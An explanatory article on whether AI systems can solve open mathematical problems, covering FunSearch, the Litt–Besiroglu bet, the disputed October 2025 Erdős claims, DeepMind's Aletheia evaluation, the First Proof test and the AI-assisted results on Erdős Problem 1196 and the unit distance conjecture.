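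However, a model that never succeeds at a type of problem has no correct attempts to learn from, and researchers cannot supply the answer to an unsolved problem. They have to train models on problems of known difficulty and hope that the skill carries over to unsolved ones. AlphaProof showed that the skill could carry over to new contest problems, though research problems were a much bigger step. In 2024, AlphaProof and a companion system for geometry solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students.

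### Gödel's theorem

Some people have argued that machines can never match human mathematicians because of a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. Skuse presents this argument as common but names nobody who holds it. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms that covers basic arithmetic and that a computer could list leaves some statements neither provable nor disprovable. A few years later, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed that no computer program can decide the truth of every mathematical statement. If P ≠ NP, no efficient program can find every reasonably short proof.

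These results do rule out a machine that solves all of mathematics, but Arora answered that nobody needs one, because a machine "just has to be better than humans." It meets that standard if it can prove every theorem that people have proved and at least one more, even if those are only a small part of all theorems. Gödel's result also gives no reason to expect a machine to fail at a particular open problem, such as the Riemann hypothesis, unless someone shows that the problem is unprovable.

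### The missing discoveries

In early 2025, Cole Wyeth argued from evidence rather than principle. Language models had by then been trained on more text than any person could read, but Wyeth wrote that they had never done anything important, had proved no theorem that anyone cared about, and had made "precisely zero novel connections or insights" in any science. Demski quotes the passage, asks readers for counterexamples, and offers a second-hand one about a chemist who was stuck on a synthesis. The chemist followed a language model's suggestion, which worked, and then couldn't find the idea anywhere online.

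The RAND commentary *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New* (June 2025) reported no known conceptual discovery by a language model comparable to August Kekulé's insight that benzene has a ring structure. Aaron Pixton, a mathematician at the University of Michigan, had seen colleagues post proofs by language models that impressed them but turned out to be bogus. He suspected that most people are worse at checking such proofs than they think.

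Reasoning models had been in wide use for only about half a year when Wyeth wrote, so they had had little time to solve an open problem. Although the lack of solved problems was strong evidence about the chatbots of 2023, it was weak evidence about later models.

Unlike most of the sceptics, Wyeth said what would count as a counterexample. In Demski's discussion, Wyeth accepted a proof of "any open conjecture in mathematics which was not constructed for the purpose". The last few words exclude conjectures invented for a model to prove. Everything in the Erdős collection qualifies, since Erdős died in 1996 and the conjecture need not be famous. But Wyeth also wrote that the standard was "conceptual knowledge production", which is a different test, because a model might settle a minor conjecture by routine means without producing a concept worth keeping.

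The RAND author doubted that AI would provide an indisputable example any time soon, because researchers disagree about what is new and important, but thought pure mathematics might be the easiest place to find one, since a computer can verify the proof. Researchers also have less to disagree about when AI solves a well-known open problem, because mathematicians decided that the problem mattered before any AI worked on it.

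### FunSearch and other early candidates

The best candidate that readers offered Demski was a new result about cap sets, which Google DeepMind's system FunSearch had found in 2023, more than a year earlier. A cap set is a set of points with no three on a line. Each point is a list of n digits, each 0, 1 or 2, and three different points lie on a line if their digits in every position add up to a multiple of 3. With two digits there are nine points, and 00, 01, 10 and 11 form a cap set. If 22 were added, the set would no longer be a cap set, because 00, 11 and 22 lie on a line.

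Mathematicians want to know how large a cap set can be. With eight digits there are 3^8 = 6,561 points, and the largest known cap set contained 496 of them until FunSearch found one with 512. A language model wrote short programs for building cap sets, and an ordinary program ran each one and measured the result. FunSearch then gave the better programs back to the model to improve. The model wrote millions of programs, and a few of them produced the set of 512.

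Wyeth called this a "very non-central example" of a language model proving something, because the model had generated programs inside a larger system, and the whole system had produced the result. Wyeth also said that DeepMind had tuned the model specially for mathematics, but it was actually a model for writing computer code. Finally, Wyeth said that DeepMind couldn't simply leave FunSearch running and collect more theorems, and Wyeth had heard of nothing that built on it. That last reason soon became outdated, because in May 2025 DeepMind released AlphaEvolve, which develops programs in a similar way for a wider range of problems.

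The objection about the larger system is more serious, but Wyeth did not specify how much of the work a language model had to do alone. Whether a cap set of size 512 exists was a real question with a definite answer, and nobody had devised it for an AI to solve. FunSearch arguably failed the criterion only because no one had conjectured the answer. The result is a much weaker example of conceptual knowledge, since it consists of a large list of points and a program that prints them.

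Another reader had used programs written by language models to settle open cases in the theory of combinatorial designs. A design arranges objects in groups so that, for example, every pair of objects shares a group equally often. Seven objects, for instance, can be arranged in seven groups of three so that every pair shares exactly one group. For many other combinations of numbers, nobody knows whether a design exists. The programs constructed several designs that had long been missing, but the reader admitted that these were fairly easy cases, which people might have found by trying enough existing methods.

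The third candidate was a mathematics paper by Ghrist, Gould and Lopez. According to the discussion, language models had suggested an interesting conjecture for it and found a clearer proof than the mathematicians' own. The models had also written many wrong proofs, which the mathematicians threw out. Wyeth said this changed the picture slightly but was unconvincing, because people had proved the result first and it might not have been new. Wyeth had tried using the models in research and constantly felt that they were almost useful, but never got any actual use from them.

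This case is hard to reconcile with the recombination argument, which implies that models should do routine work correctly but contribute no ideas. Here the models contributed ideas but got routine work wrong. A commenter also warned that if a person who filters a model's suggestions gets all the credit for the insight, models will seem to have no insights until they can do the filtering too, and their progress will then look like a sudden jump.

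### From contest problems to research

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced that their models had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Ernest Davis, an AI researcher at New York University, therefore lost a $100 bet with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson that no AI would win gold by 4 December 2026. Davis's forecast was very clear, but it was about contest problems, whose setters know the answers, rather than open problems.

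Litt responded to the news with a warning against reading too much into it, which Willison (2025) reproduced. Contestants spend an average of an hour and a half on each Olympiad problem, while good research takes months or years. Six months of full-time work is about 1,000 hours, nearly 700 times as long. Litt listed five likely obstacles, and said that they also stand in the way of AI in many other jobs:

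- long context, meaning the amount of earlier work a model can take into account
- long-term planning
- consistency
- unclear rewards
- a lack of training data

Consistency matters more as an argument gets longer. If each step is right with probability 0.99 and nobody corrects the mistakes, all the steps of a 50-step argument are right with probability 0.99^50, or about 61%. For 500 steps, the probability is 0.7%. A model can do far better if it finds and repairs its own mistakes, or if Lean checks its work along the way. Length was still a limit in May 2026, when Castelvecchi reported that the proofs from current models ran to three or four pages at most. Thang Luong of Google DeepMind said that models inside Google could already do better and might soon reach ten pages, but that a hundred was beyond them.

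Unclear rewards limit the training method that Arora praised. A program can grade a finished proof, but it can't easily assess whether an unfinished idea is worth another month of work or whether a new definition will be useful. The shortage of data makes this worse, because mathematicians publish their finished proofs but rarely the failed attempts that came before them.

Litt didn't claim to know that these were the real obstacles, and allowed that some or all of them might soon disappear or might already have disappeared. In the same comment, written in July 2025, Litt was firmer about whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was clearly on the horizon: "Obviously not." The proof arrived sixteen months later. Litt had spoken only about what was clearly in view at the time, but anyone who took the remark as a guide to the next few years would have been badly misled.

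### Litt's bet with Besiroglu

Litt had quantified these doubts in March 2025 in a bet with Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Mechanize, which builds training environments for AI. Besiroglu bet that AI would be writing papers of the highest quality by 2030, and Litt bet that it would not. Besiroglu (2025) set out the terms on Manifold in *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k*. Weeks before the bet, Litt had described o3-mini-high, then a leading reasoning model, as "orders of magnitude less useful" than an expert colleague for talking through a problem, though still useful.

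| Term | What Besiroglu needs in order to win |
|---|---|
| Quality | Papers as good as those in the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the most selective journals, in 2025 |
| Subject | Number theory |
| Autonomy | New research by the AI, with no detailed mathematical guidance |
| Cost | At most $100,000 of computing per paper, not adjusted for inflation |
| Deadline | The best models of March 2030 can do it |
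| Repeatability | A general ability to produce such papers, although one exceptional result could be enough |
| Judge | Litt |

Litt gave odds of 3:1, so Litt loses three units if AI succeeds and gains one if it fails. If p is the probability of success, Litt's expected gain is

(1 − p) × 1 − p × 3 = 1 − 4p

which is zero at p = 1/4. Someone who thought success more likely than 25% would expect to lose money by offering these odds. The odds therefore show that Litt put the chance at 25% or less, and that Besiroglu put it at 25% or more. They don't reveal either person's exact estimate.

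Litt's bet is about whether AI will match the best mathematicians reliably and at a similar price. Litt allowed roughly a one-in-four chance of that within five years, which is far from saying "never". Litt also expected AI to settle minor open conjectures soon, and even dozens of such proofs would not have affected the bet. Marginal Revolution quotes Litt in February 2026 as doubting that any "mystical aspect" of research is closed to models in principle. By then, Litt expected to lose the bet.

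The two men's descriptions of the bet differ a little. In the version that Marginal Revolution quotes, the papers must match "the best few" of 2025, which sounds stricter than the standard of a journal that, according to one Manifold trader, publishes about 40 papers a year. Litt said on Manifold that the $100,000 was a rough estimate of what it costs to have a top mathematician produce an *Annals* paper. Litt was also unsure what should happen if models could write great papers in some parts of number theory but not in others. Litt, who is both a party to the bet and its judge, promised to favour Besiroglu in an unclear case.

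Litt's example of an exceptional result was an autonomous proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Whether the proof of November 2026 qualifies depends on what counts as "autonomous", because Alpöge worked on it with Claude.

Traders in Besiroglu's market were more optimistic than Litt, and at one point gave AI a 63% chance. One trader who disagreed put the chance in single digits, saying that public models made serious mistakes whenever a question was not standard, and that a paper might need more than 25 pages of unusual derivations without an error. Another was inclined to bet against AI but worried that a company might claim success when people had secretly guided the work.

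A third trader reasoned from the price. At $100,000 a paper, the 40 papers that the *Annals* publishes in a year would cost $4 million, and a hundred times as many would cost $400 million. The trader guessed that this larger output would be worth more than all the mathematical research that people do in a year. Since AI companies could easily afford it, and could spend similar sums on having AI improve AI, the trader concluded that a win for Besiroglu would mean runaway progress was already under way. This is a reason to think a win would be momentous, but it makes a win seem unlikely only to someone who already considers runaway progress by 2030 unlikely.

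After DeepMind released AlphaEvolve, one of the optimists, who admitted they were not a mathematician, suggested that an AI might get around the need for deep theory by searching for a construction that experts believed impossible and then writing a paper on its consequences. OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture a year later began in much the same way, with arrangements of points that Erdős had thought could not exist.

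## How a claimed solution to an open problem is checked

A correct proof doesn't by itself show that AI has solved an open problem. Someone may have published a solution years earlier, or the proof may answer a different question from the one intended. If a computer has checked the proof, people must still compare the formal statement with the original problem. They must also check whether the argument came from an existing paper, how much of the work a person did, and whether anyone was interested in the answer. OpenAI's best-known false claim about the Erdős problems, made in October 2025, was about solutions that mathematicians had already published.

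### The October 2025 claim about GPT-5

The search for lost solutions began with Problem 339, a question about sums of whole numbers in a 100-page paper by Erdős and Ronald Graham. About 700 later works cite the paper, so a person would need a very long time to search them for a solution. Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, gave GPT-5 a screenshot of the problem's web page. It found a published solution on the first attempt, as Bubeck, Coester and colleagues (2025) report in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*. Sawhney then contacted Mark Sellke, a mathematician who had recently joined OpenAI, and according to Scientific American they looked for more lost solutions together.

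eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* gives the order of the posts on X. Sellke's post credited GPT-5 with identifying ten problems "listed as open" and getting a good part of the way on eleven more. Then Kevin Weil, the company's vice president for science, wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", and that all of them had been open for decades. Sellke's wording was accurate, if easy to misread, because the website did list the problems as open. Weil's was false.

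Bloom, who runs the website, replied on 17 October that Weil's post was "a dramatic misrepresentation". Slashdot's *OpenAI's 'Embarrassing' Math* (2025) quotes Bloom's explanation that GPT-5 had "found references" that solved the problems. On the website, "open" meant only that Bloom knew of no paper with a solution. The Decoder quoted the word as "misinterpretation", but eWeek, Slashdot and Smithsonian Magazine's *Mathematicians Puzzled Over a Famous Problem for 80 Years* have "misrepresentation", a more serious charge.

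Among OpenAI's rivals, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also called the episode "embarrassing", and LeCun wrote that OpenAI's staff had been "hoisted by their own GPTards". Weil deleted his post, and according to The Decoder the OpenAI researchers removed most of the others and admitted the mistake. The Decoder also criticised Bubeck for using the ambiguous phrase "found solutions" when he knew what GPT-5 had done. By 22 October Bloomberg had run an opinion column on the affair, *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, in which Olson (2025) wrote that the model had merely scraped answers off the internet.

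In November, Bubeck and colleagues correctly described the result as "locating previously published solutions". They list ten problems, but the solution to Problem 883 covers only the second of its two parts. They also list ten cases of partial progress in the literature, one fewer than the posts had claimed.

The search was harder than Olson's description suggests. The paper that settles Problem 515 proves a more general theorem in different vocabulary and doesn't mention Erdős or the problem, so GPT-5 had to recognise that the problem was a special case. The solution to Problem 1043 is a brief side comment between two theorems in a 1961 paper, and it relies on an earlier paper in German. Even the person who wrote the 1961 paper's published review overlooked it. Finding these solutions was useful, but it wasn't evidence that GPT-5 could solve a problem nobody had solved.

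### What the episode changed

People outside OpenAI could not test most of what it said about its unreleased models, so they had to rely on the company's account. After October, they had reason to doubt both that account and the "open" label. When OpenAI announced its unit distance result in May 2026, a TechCrunch report reproduced in Slashdot's *OpenAI Claims It Solved an 80-Year-Old Math Problem* brought up Weil's post almost at once. According to Smithsonian Magazine, OpenAI was more careful this time. The company published the result with remarks by nine outside mathematicians, Alon, Bloom and colleagues. Bloom, who had exposed the earlier claim, was now among those vouching for the new result.

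The episode also led Bloom, Tao and others to start posting unsuccessful literature searches on the problem pages. Bubeck and colleagues call such a search a "soft certificate" that no published solution exists. It is soft because some results are hard to find online. After an AI model solved Problem 281 in January 2026, for example, a contributor to the site noticed that an old theorem by C. A. Rogers made the problem easy. Few papers cite the theorem, and it doesn't seem to be available online.

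Tao also started a public log of AI contributions to the Erdős problems, on a wiki that the community helps maintain. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) traces the log to the burst of attention that followed October's announcement. The log sorts contributions by kind, so that a literature search doesn't count as a new proof. This distinction greatly affects the totals. Scientific American reported that AI tools had helped move about 100 problems into the "solved" column since October, mostly by finding old papers.

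Even a careful log is easy to misuse. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) counts problems and entries separately, because several entries can concern the same problem. A success rate also can't be calculated from the log, because people report successes far more often than failures. Measuring that rate requires trying a fixed set of problems and publishing every outcome.

### Answering the intended question

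In December 2025, Google DeepMind spent eight days running Aletheia, a research agent built on its Gemini Deep Think model, on the 700 Erdős problems then listed as open. Aletheia writes a proof in ordinary mathematical English, then checks and revises it. On Tao's advice, Feng and colleagues gave prominence to the failures as well as the successes.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
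| Answers that passed Aletheia's own check | 212 |
| Answers that people could mark right or wrong | 200 |
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct for the intended question | 13 |
| Apparently new, at least in part | 5 |

Fifty of the 63 correct proofs were worthless because they solved a problem Erdős had not meant to pose. Often a technical term had one meaning on the site and another, equally valid one in Aletheia's proof. In other cases the site or Erdős himself had left out a condition, which made the problem too easy. Bubeck and colleagues had already used GPT-5 to correct a misprint of this kind in Problem 1041.

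Problem 75 shows how hard such a flaw can be to find. It asks about an infinite graph, a network of points and lines, that needs uncountably many colours if no two connected points may share one. Aletheia gave a correct, nontrivial answer to the question as written. The team learned that the question itself was misstated only after consulting outside experts. The site had copied it accurately from a 1995 paper by Erdős that contained the error, though Erdős had stated the problem correctly elsewhere.

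A problem may also need to be reconstructed before anyone can solve it. In January 2026, Tao described the AI solution of Problem 728 as in the spirit of the problem "as reconstructed" by the site's community. The people who decide what Erdős meant therefore have some influence over whether a solution counts.

### Checking the proof and its formal version

The table also shows why a model's approval of its own proof is weak evidence. If all the answers that Aletheia rejected were wrong, its check caught 488 of 625 wrong answers, or 78%. But there were so many wrong answers that those that passed still outnumbered the right ones by more than two to one. When most proofs are wrong, a checker has to catch nearly all of the wrong ones for its approval to be strong evidence.

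Bloom told Quanta Magazine that people without much mathematical training were posting papers of 100 to 200 pages in which AI had written the proof, checked it and produced the text, and that nobody had read these papers or was going to. Liam Price, one of the two enthusiasts behind the solution of Problem 728, also had fresh copies of a chatbot check earlier answers. But Price admits he doesn't know enough to verify the final proofs, and he relied on Kevin Barreto to find mathematicians who could.

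Lean can replace the human referee for the logic of a proof, but not for the other checks. If the wording of a problem is flawed, an accurate formal translation has the same flaw, and Lean will accept a trivial proof of the flawed statement. A formal proof may also be a translation of an existing one. *From Solvers to Research* describes a system called LeanMarathon that took seven theorems covering four Erdős problems from two existing papers and formalised them.

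### Old arguments, human help and importance

A model can reproduce a published proof without citing it, and the user may take the proof for a discovery. Two computer scientists, Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan, asked GPT-5 about a problem in coding theory that had interested them for years. GPT-5 first gave several faulty arguments, one of which cited a nonexistent online discussion. It then gave an elegant and correct proof of a lower bound, which the two researchers showed was exact. They later learned that Noga Alon had published the same result, with the same proof as GPT-5's, nearly three years earlier. When someone started over and asked GPT-5 whether it knew anything about the question, it named Alon's paper.

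Feng and colleagues call this danger "subconscious plagiarism". They checked Aletheia's written reasoning for copying from papers it had found, but this can't reveal what the model absorbed in training. For Problem 397, both Aletheia and a combination of GPT-5.2 Pro and the proof system Aristotle found the same simple counterexample. The problem turned out to be a variant of a problem from a 2012 Chinese team selection test for the Mathematical Olympiad. A new result may also rely on a known method. Barreto says the solutions to Problems 401, 728 and 729 closely follow earlier human arguments, apparently those of the mathematician Carl Pomerance.

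How much credit the model deserves also depends on what people contributed. The solution to Problem 848 was new mathematics, but Bubeck and colleagues say that GPT-5's idea settled the problem only when combined with suggestions that three people had already posted on the site. Barreto and Price found that GPT-5.2 did better when they falsely indicated that a problem was easy. Such a prompt contains no mathematical ideas, so the resulting solution can still count as autonomous. Tao called the solution of Problem 728 "more or less" autonomous, because the model had received some feedback on a first attempt.

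A correct solution may still have little value. Aletheia's solution to Problem 1089 had already appeared as an offhand remark in a 1981 paper, whose authors seem not to have known that they were answering a question from Erdős. Feng and colleagues suspect that people had also found many of the solutions for which they could find no earlier publication, but had not thought them worth publishing. They judged that none of their five apparently new results would make a research paper by itself, and that some were at the level of a graduate exercise.

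### Problem 1051 from start to finish

Feng and colleagues considered Problem 1051 the best of the five. It concerns an increasing sequence of whole numbers that grows extremely fast. For some number c greater than 1, the nth term a_n must eventually exceed c^(2^n), so the number of digits roughly doubles at each step. Erdős asked whether the sum

1/(a₁a₂) + 1/(a₂a₃) + 1/(a₃a₄) + …

is always irrational, meaning that it can't equal a fraction p/q of two whole numbers. Aletheia proved that it is. The idea is easiest to follow with the sequence 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, where each term is the square of the one before.

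1. Suppose the sum equals p/q. Multiply everything by q and by the first three terms, 4 × 16 × 256 = 16,384.
2. The total is now a whole number, and so are the first two fractions in the sum. The rest must therefore be a whole number too, and since it is positive it must be at least 1.
3. The rest is about q × 16,384/(256 × 65,536), or q/1,024. So q is at least 1,024.
4. Do the same with the first four terms, and q must be at least 262,144. Each further term raises the minimum, without limit, so no q is large enough.

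This works because the fractions shrink faster than the product of the terms grows. If a_n grows like L^(2^n), the product of the first n terms grows like L^(2 × 2^n), while the rest of the sum shrinks like L^(−3 × 2^n). Other sequences can grow unevenly, which makes the proof harder. Aletheia showed that if the sum were rational, the growth would have to settle to a steady rate L. Comparing the product with the rest of the sum then gives L² ≥ L³, which is impossible when L is greater than 1.

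| Check | Result for Problem 1051 |
|---|---|
| Was it still open? | Apparently. The team found work on closely related problems, but nothing that fully settled this one |
| Was it the intended question? | Yes, in the judgment of the team's experts |
| Was the proof correct? | Yes, after they corrected a minor error about strict inequalities |
| Was there a formal version? | Yes, Barreto formalised the solution in Lean |
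| Was the argument known? | It uses a classical idea, but the team saw no obvious human source for the whole |
| What did people do? | They picked it out from the other answers, corrected it and rewrote it, but kept its mathematical core |
| Did it matter? | Mildly |

A checker must also compare the formal statement with the original question. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 1051* gives the growth condition in Lean, and it matches the original. Aletheia's written theorem is about positive integers, whereas the original wording is just "integers". This difference doesn't affect the result, because the growth condition allows only a few terms at the start to be negative, and they change the sum by a rational amount. A term equal to zero would leave the sum undefined, so the question must exclude it.

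People involved in the project did most of the grading. Feng and colleagues "tentatively" believed that Aletheia had resolved a "slightly non-trivial" problem by itself. Barreto, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Irrationality of Rapidly Converging Series*, state without qualification that it did so autonomously, but four of the five had also worked on the DeepMind study. Their paper is better evidence that the result had value. Working with Aletheia and Gemini Deep Think, they showed that a much slower rate of growth is enough, with the golden ratio, about 1.618, replacing the 2 in 2^n. Few of the other AI solutions of the time led to a further theorem.

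The team was right to be cautious about novelty. It had once counted nine new autonomous solutions, but cut the number to five after searching the literature and consulting outside experts. The first version of the paper listed those five as new and eight others as old. Quanta Magazine later gave the figures as four new and nine old, and *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) also gives four new. The team spent longer checking for earlier solutions and for the problems' intended meaning than checking the proofs.

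### First Proof

The literature search is unnecessary if the people who set a problem have solved it and kept the answer private. Eleven mathematicians, including Hairer, released a test based on this idea in February 2026. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) contains ten questions from their own research, mostly lemmas, which are smaller results used to prove a larger theorem. They had a proof of each, about five pages long or less, and had never posted it online or presented it in a talk. They put encrypted answers on a website, gave everyone about a week to try the questions, and released the answers on 13 February.

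One of the easier questions to state concerns polynomials whose roots are all real numbers. A standard operation combines two polynomials of the same degree into a third. For quadratics, the squared gap between the roots of the third polynomial equals the sum of the squared gaps for the original two, so gaps of 3 and 4 produce a gap of 5. For higher degrees, a more complicated formula measures how far apart the roots are. The question was whether the value for the third polynomial is always at least the sum of the values for the original two.

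OpenAI's model produced about five correct proofs and Aletheia six. With only ten questions, a difference of one doesn't show that either system is better. The scores are also unofficial, because the organisers did not grade the answers or enforce any rules about human help. They had asked participants to share complete transcripts, which would at least let others see what humans had contributed.

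The results were better than the organisers' own trials had suggested. In those trials, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deepthink had a single attempt at many of the questions and struggled with most of those, though the organisers expected further prompting to produce better answers. The companies had a week, and could use unreleased systems and make many attempts.

A model is allowed to search the internet, but there is no published proof to find, and it cannot have memorised one in training. The mathematicians wrote the questions, so they know what each one means, and graders can compare a model's proof with theirs. Companies can't choose the ten questions to suit their models, so the models' failures are visible too. The organisers took no money from AI companies and did no work for them, whereas OpenAI funded the earlier FrontierMath benchmark and has access to some of its problems and solutions.

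The secrecy was not quite perfect, because Abouzaid and colleagues had tried about 20 questions on commercial models before choosing ten. They opted out of having their chats used for training, but Google still keeps such data for three days and OpenAI for 30. They also dropped any question for which a model found an existing answer, so the final ten were not a random sample of what mathematicians work on.

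People had already solved every question in First Proof, and participants knew that each had a short proof, so it doesn't test whether AI can solve problems that people have failed to solve. With an open problem, nobody knows whether the proof will take five pages or 500, or whether current methods are enough. The test also leaves out choosing questions and inventing new definitions and theories, which Abouzaid and colleagues regard as most of the important work in modern research. Many of the lemmas would not have been worth publishing alone.

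The second round, in June 2026, was a formal benchmark with graded answers. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) covers four systems: OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three programs that university teams built to direct publicly available models. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) singles out the project as an independent assessment of AI on "genuinely novel mathematics".

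## Which open problems AI has solved

The questions in First Proof already had answers when the models tried them, but Problem 1196 of the Erdős collection and the unit distance conjecture were still open after decades of work by specialists. AI settled Problem 1196 in April 2026 and the unit distance conjecture in May, each time with an approach that people had overlooked or given up on.

### Problem 1196 on primitive sets

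A set of whole numbers is primitive if no number in it divides another. The primes form a primitive set. So do the numbers from 51 to 100, because twice any of them is more than 100. The set {2, 3, 6} isn't primitive, since 2 divides 6.

Erdős measured primitive sets with a sum in which each number a contributes 1/(a log a), where log is the natural logarithm. The number 2 contributes 0.72, 3 contributes 0.30, and all the primes together contribute about 1.64. Erdős conjectured that no primitive set has a larger sum, and Jared Duker Lichtman, a mathematician now at Stanford, proved it in 2022. Problem 1196, which Erdős posed with András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi in 1966, is about primitive sets that contain only large numbers. They conjectured that if every number in the set is at least x, the sum is at most 1 plus an error that shrinks to zero as x grows. Nobody can lower that limit of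 1, because the numbers with exactly k prime factors form a primitive set whose sum approaches 1 as k increases. Lichtman had brought the upper limit down to about 1.399 but could not lower it further.

Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training in mathematics, didn't know this history. He gave the problem to GPT-5.4 Pro, which solved it from a single prompt, according to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*. The model took about 80 minutes to find a solution and another 30 to write it up, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem*. Tao told Scientific American that everyone who had worked on the problem began with the same standard moves, and so "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one".

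The wrong turn is easiest to see with chains. A chain is a list in which each number divides the next, such as 1, 2, 4, 12. Suppose a random procedure produces chains, and let P(n) be the probability that a chain contains n. A primitive set shares at most one number with any chain, so the probabilities for all its members add up to at most 1. If P(n) is very close to 1/(n log n) for every large n, the Erdős sum of a primitive set of large numbers can't be much more than 1. The task is then to find a procedure with those probabilities.

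Earlier work had, in effect, used a procedure built on the largest prime factor. Read downwards, its chain from 12 divides by the largest remaining prime factor at each step, giving 12, 4, 2, 1. Tao explains in his blog post *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (What's new, 2026) that this favours numbers whose largest prime factor is small. The procedure passes through n with a probability of about 0.56/(n log p), where p is the largest prime factor of n. When p is nearly as large as n, the probability is only about 0.56/(n log n), so the method proves only that the sum is at most about 1/0.56, or 1.78. Lichtman's bound of 1.399 improved on this but was still well above 1.

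GPT-5.4 Pro's solution relied on a different way of taking a number apart. A standard formula splits the logarithm of a number among the primes and prime powers that divide it. For 12, these are 2, 4 and 3, and the formula is log 12 = log 2 + log 2 + log 3. Dividing each term by log 12 turns the terms into probabilities:

- divide by 2, leaving 6, with probability log 2/log 12 ≈ 0.28
- divide by 4, leaving 3, also with probability 0.28
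- divide by 3, leaving 4, with probability log 3/log 12 ≈ 0.44

The largest prime is still the likeliest to go first, but it no longer has to, and this removes the bias. Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains*, show that a version of the procedure that runs upwards from 1 passes through n with probability

P(n) ≈ 1/(n log n) × (1 − 1.15/log n)

For large n the second factor is close to 1, so if every member of the set is at least x, the sum is at most about 1 + 1.15/log x. This bound is about 1.08 when x is a million, and it falls towards 1 as x grows, as the conjecture requires.

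Tao credits the model's solution with introducing this use of random chains, although the solution didn't present the argument in quite these terms. Lichtman called the raw output "actually quite poor" and said an expert had to work out what it meant. But Alexeev and colleagues, who include Price, Lichtman and Tao, credit the initial proof to an autonomous run of GPT-5.4 Pro. Math Inc. has since used its own AI system to formalise a version of the proof in Lean.

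The method also settled other questions. A similar autonomous run proved Problem 1217, another 1966 conjecture, about long chains inside sets of numbers. With varying amounts of AI help, the group found a shorter proof of Lichtman's 2022 theorem and proved a corrected form of the Banks–Martin conjecture, which specialists had seen as unifying the whole subject. Another user, Przemek Chojecki, adapted the method with GPT-5.4 to answer Problem 858.

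Problem 1196 meets the condition that Wyeth had accepted a year earlier, because it was an open conjecture that nobody had constructed for an AI to prove. It also comes closer than the 2023 cap sets to Wyeth's other standard, conceptual knowledge, because mathematicians got a reusable method from it. Tao suspected that the problem had been easier than people expected, and told Scientific American that its long-term significance was still unclear.

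### The unit distance conjecture

The unit distance problem had a much higher reputation. Bloom put it on a list of the top ten Erdős problems on 16 April 2026, partly to answer people who had concluded from AI's solutions to easier ones that all Erdős problems were trivial. OpenAI announced the disproof on 20 May.

A line of n points spaced 1 apart has n − 1 pairs at distance exactly 1, and a square grid with the same spacing has about 2n. Erdős got more pairs by shrinking the grid. If neighbouring points are 1/√65 apart, two points are exactly 1 apart when one lies a steps across and b steps up from the other and a² + b² = 65. Since 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7², there are 16 such moves, counting all directions. A point well inside the grid therefore has 16 partners, which gives about 8 pairs per point instead of 2.

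The number of moves depends on the prime factors. Replacing 65 = 5 × 13 with 1,105 = 5 × 13 × 17 doubles the moves to 32, and each new prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 doubles them again. But each new prime is larger than the last, and the grid has to be wide compared with the moves, so every doubling requires a bigger increase in the number of points. The resulting number of pairs is

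n^(1 + C/log log n)

for some constant C. Because log log n grows without limit, though extremely slowly, the exponent sinks towards 1. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better. The best proven upper limit, from 1984, is a multiple of n^(4/3), which left a wide gap.

OpenAI's model proved that, for some fixed ε above zero, there are arrangements with at least n^(1+ε) pairs for infinitely many values of n. According to OpenAI (2026), Will Sawin of Princeton then showed that ε can be 0.014. The new arrangements are no improvement for any number of points a person could draw. If C were 1, C/log log n would stay above 0.014 until n had more than 10^30 digits. But the conjecture was about what happens as n grows without limit, and C/log log n eventually falls below any fixed ε.

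The construction treats each point on a grid as a number a + bi, where i² = −1. A move of length 1 is then a number of size 1, such as (3 + 4i)/5. These numbers arise because some ordinary primes factorise further in this system. For instance, 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i), and (2 + i)/(2 − i) = (3 + 4i)/5. Each such prime doubles the number of moves because either factor can be the numerator.

The model kept this idea but replaced the numbers a + bi with larger number systems called number fields. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified proof that goes roughly as follows.

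1. Choose a number field in which each number has f complex coordinates, so that its whole numbers form a grid in a space of 2f dimensions. For the numbers a + bi, f is 1.
2. Take one ordinary prime, such as 101. Among the numbers a + bi it splits into a single pair of factors, (10 + i)(10 − i), but in a suitable field it splits into f pairs. Each pair offers separate choices, so the number of moves grows like a constant raised to the power f. Each move has size 1 in every coordinate.
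3. Refine the grid so that it includes these moves, and take all its points inside a region of fixed radius. The number of points is also at most a constant raised to the power f.
4. Keep only one coordinate of each point. This flattens the arrangement onto a plane, and any two points that differed by a move are still exactly 1 apart.

Assume that, as f increases, the average point always has at least c^f partners, where c is greater than 1, and that the number of points, n, is at most B^f. The average point then has at least n^ε partners, where ε = log c/log B. With c = 2 and B = 1,000, ε is about 0.1 however large f becomes. In Erdős's grid, each doubling of the moves multiplied the number of points by a larger factor than the previous doubling did, whereas here each increase of 1 in f multiplies the limit on the number of points by the same factor, B.

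This requires infinitely many number fields whose grids don't become too sparse as f grows. A theorem of Golod and Shafarevich provides them, and number theorists had already used such fields for other purposes. In the worked example with 101, c is barely above 1 and B is enormous, so ε is only about 6 × 10^−38. That figure comes from the simplified human proof. Devlin attributes it to the chatbot, but the original proof gave no figure.

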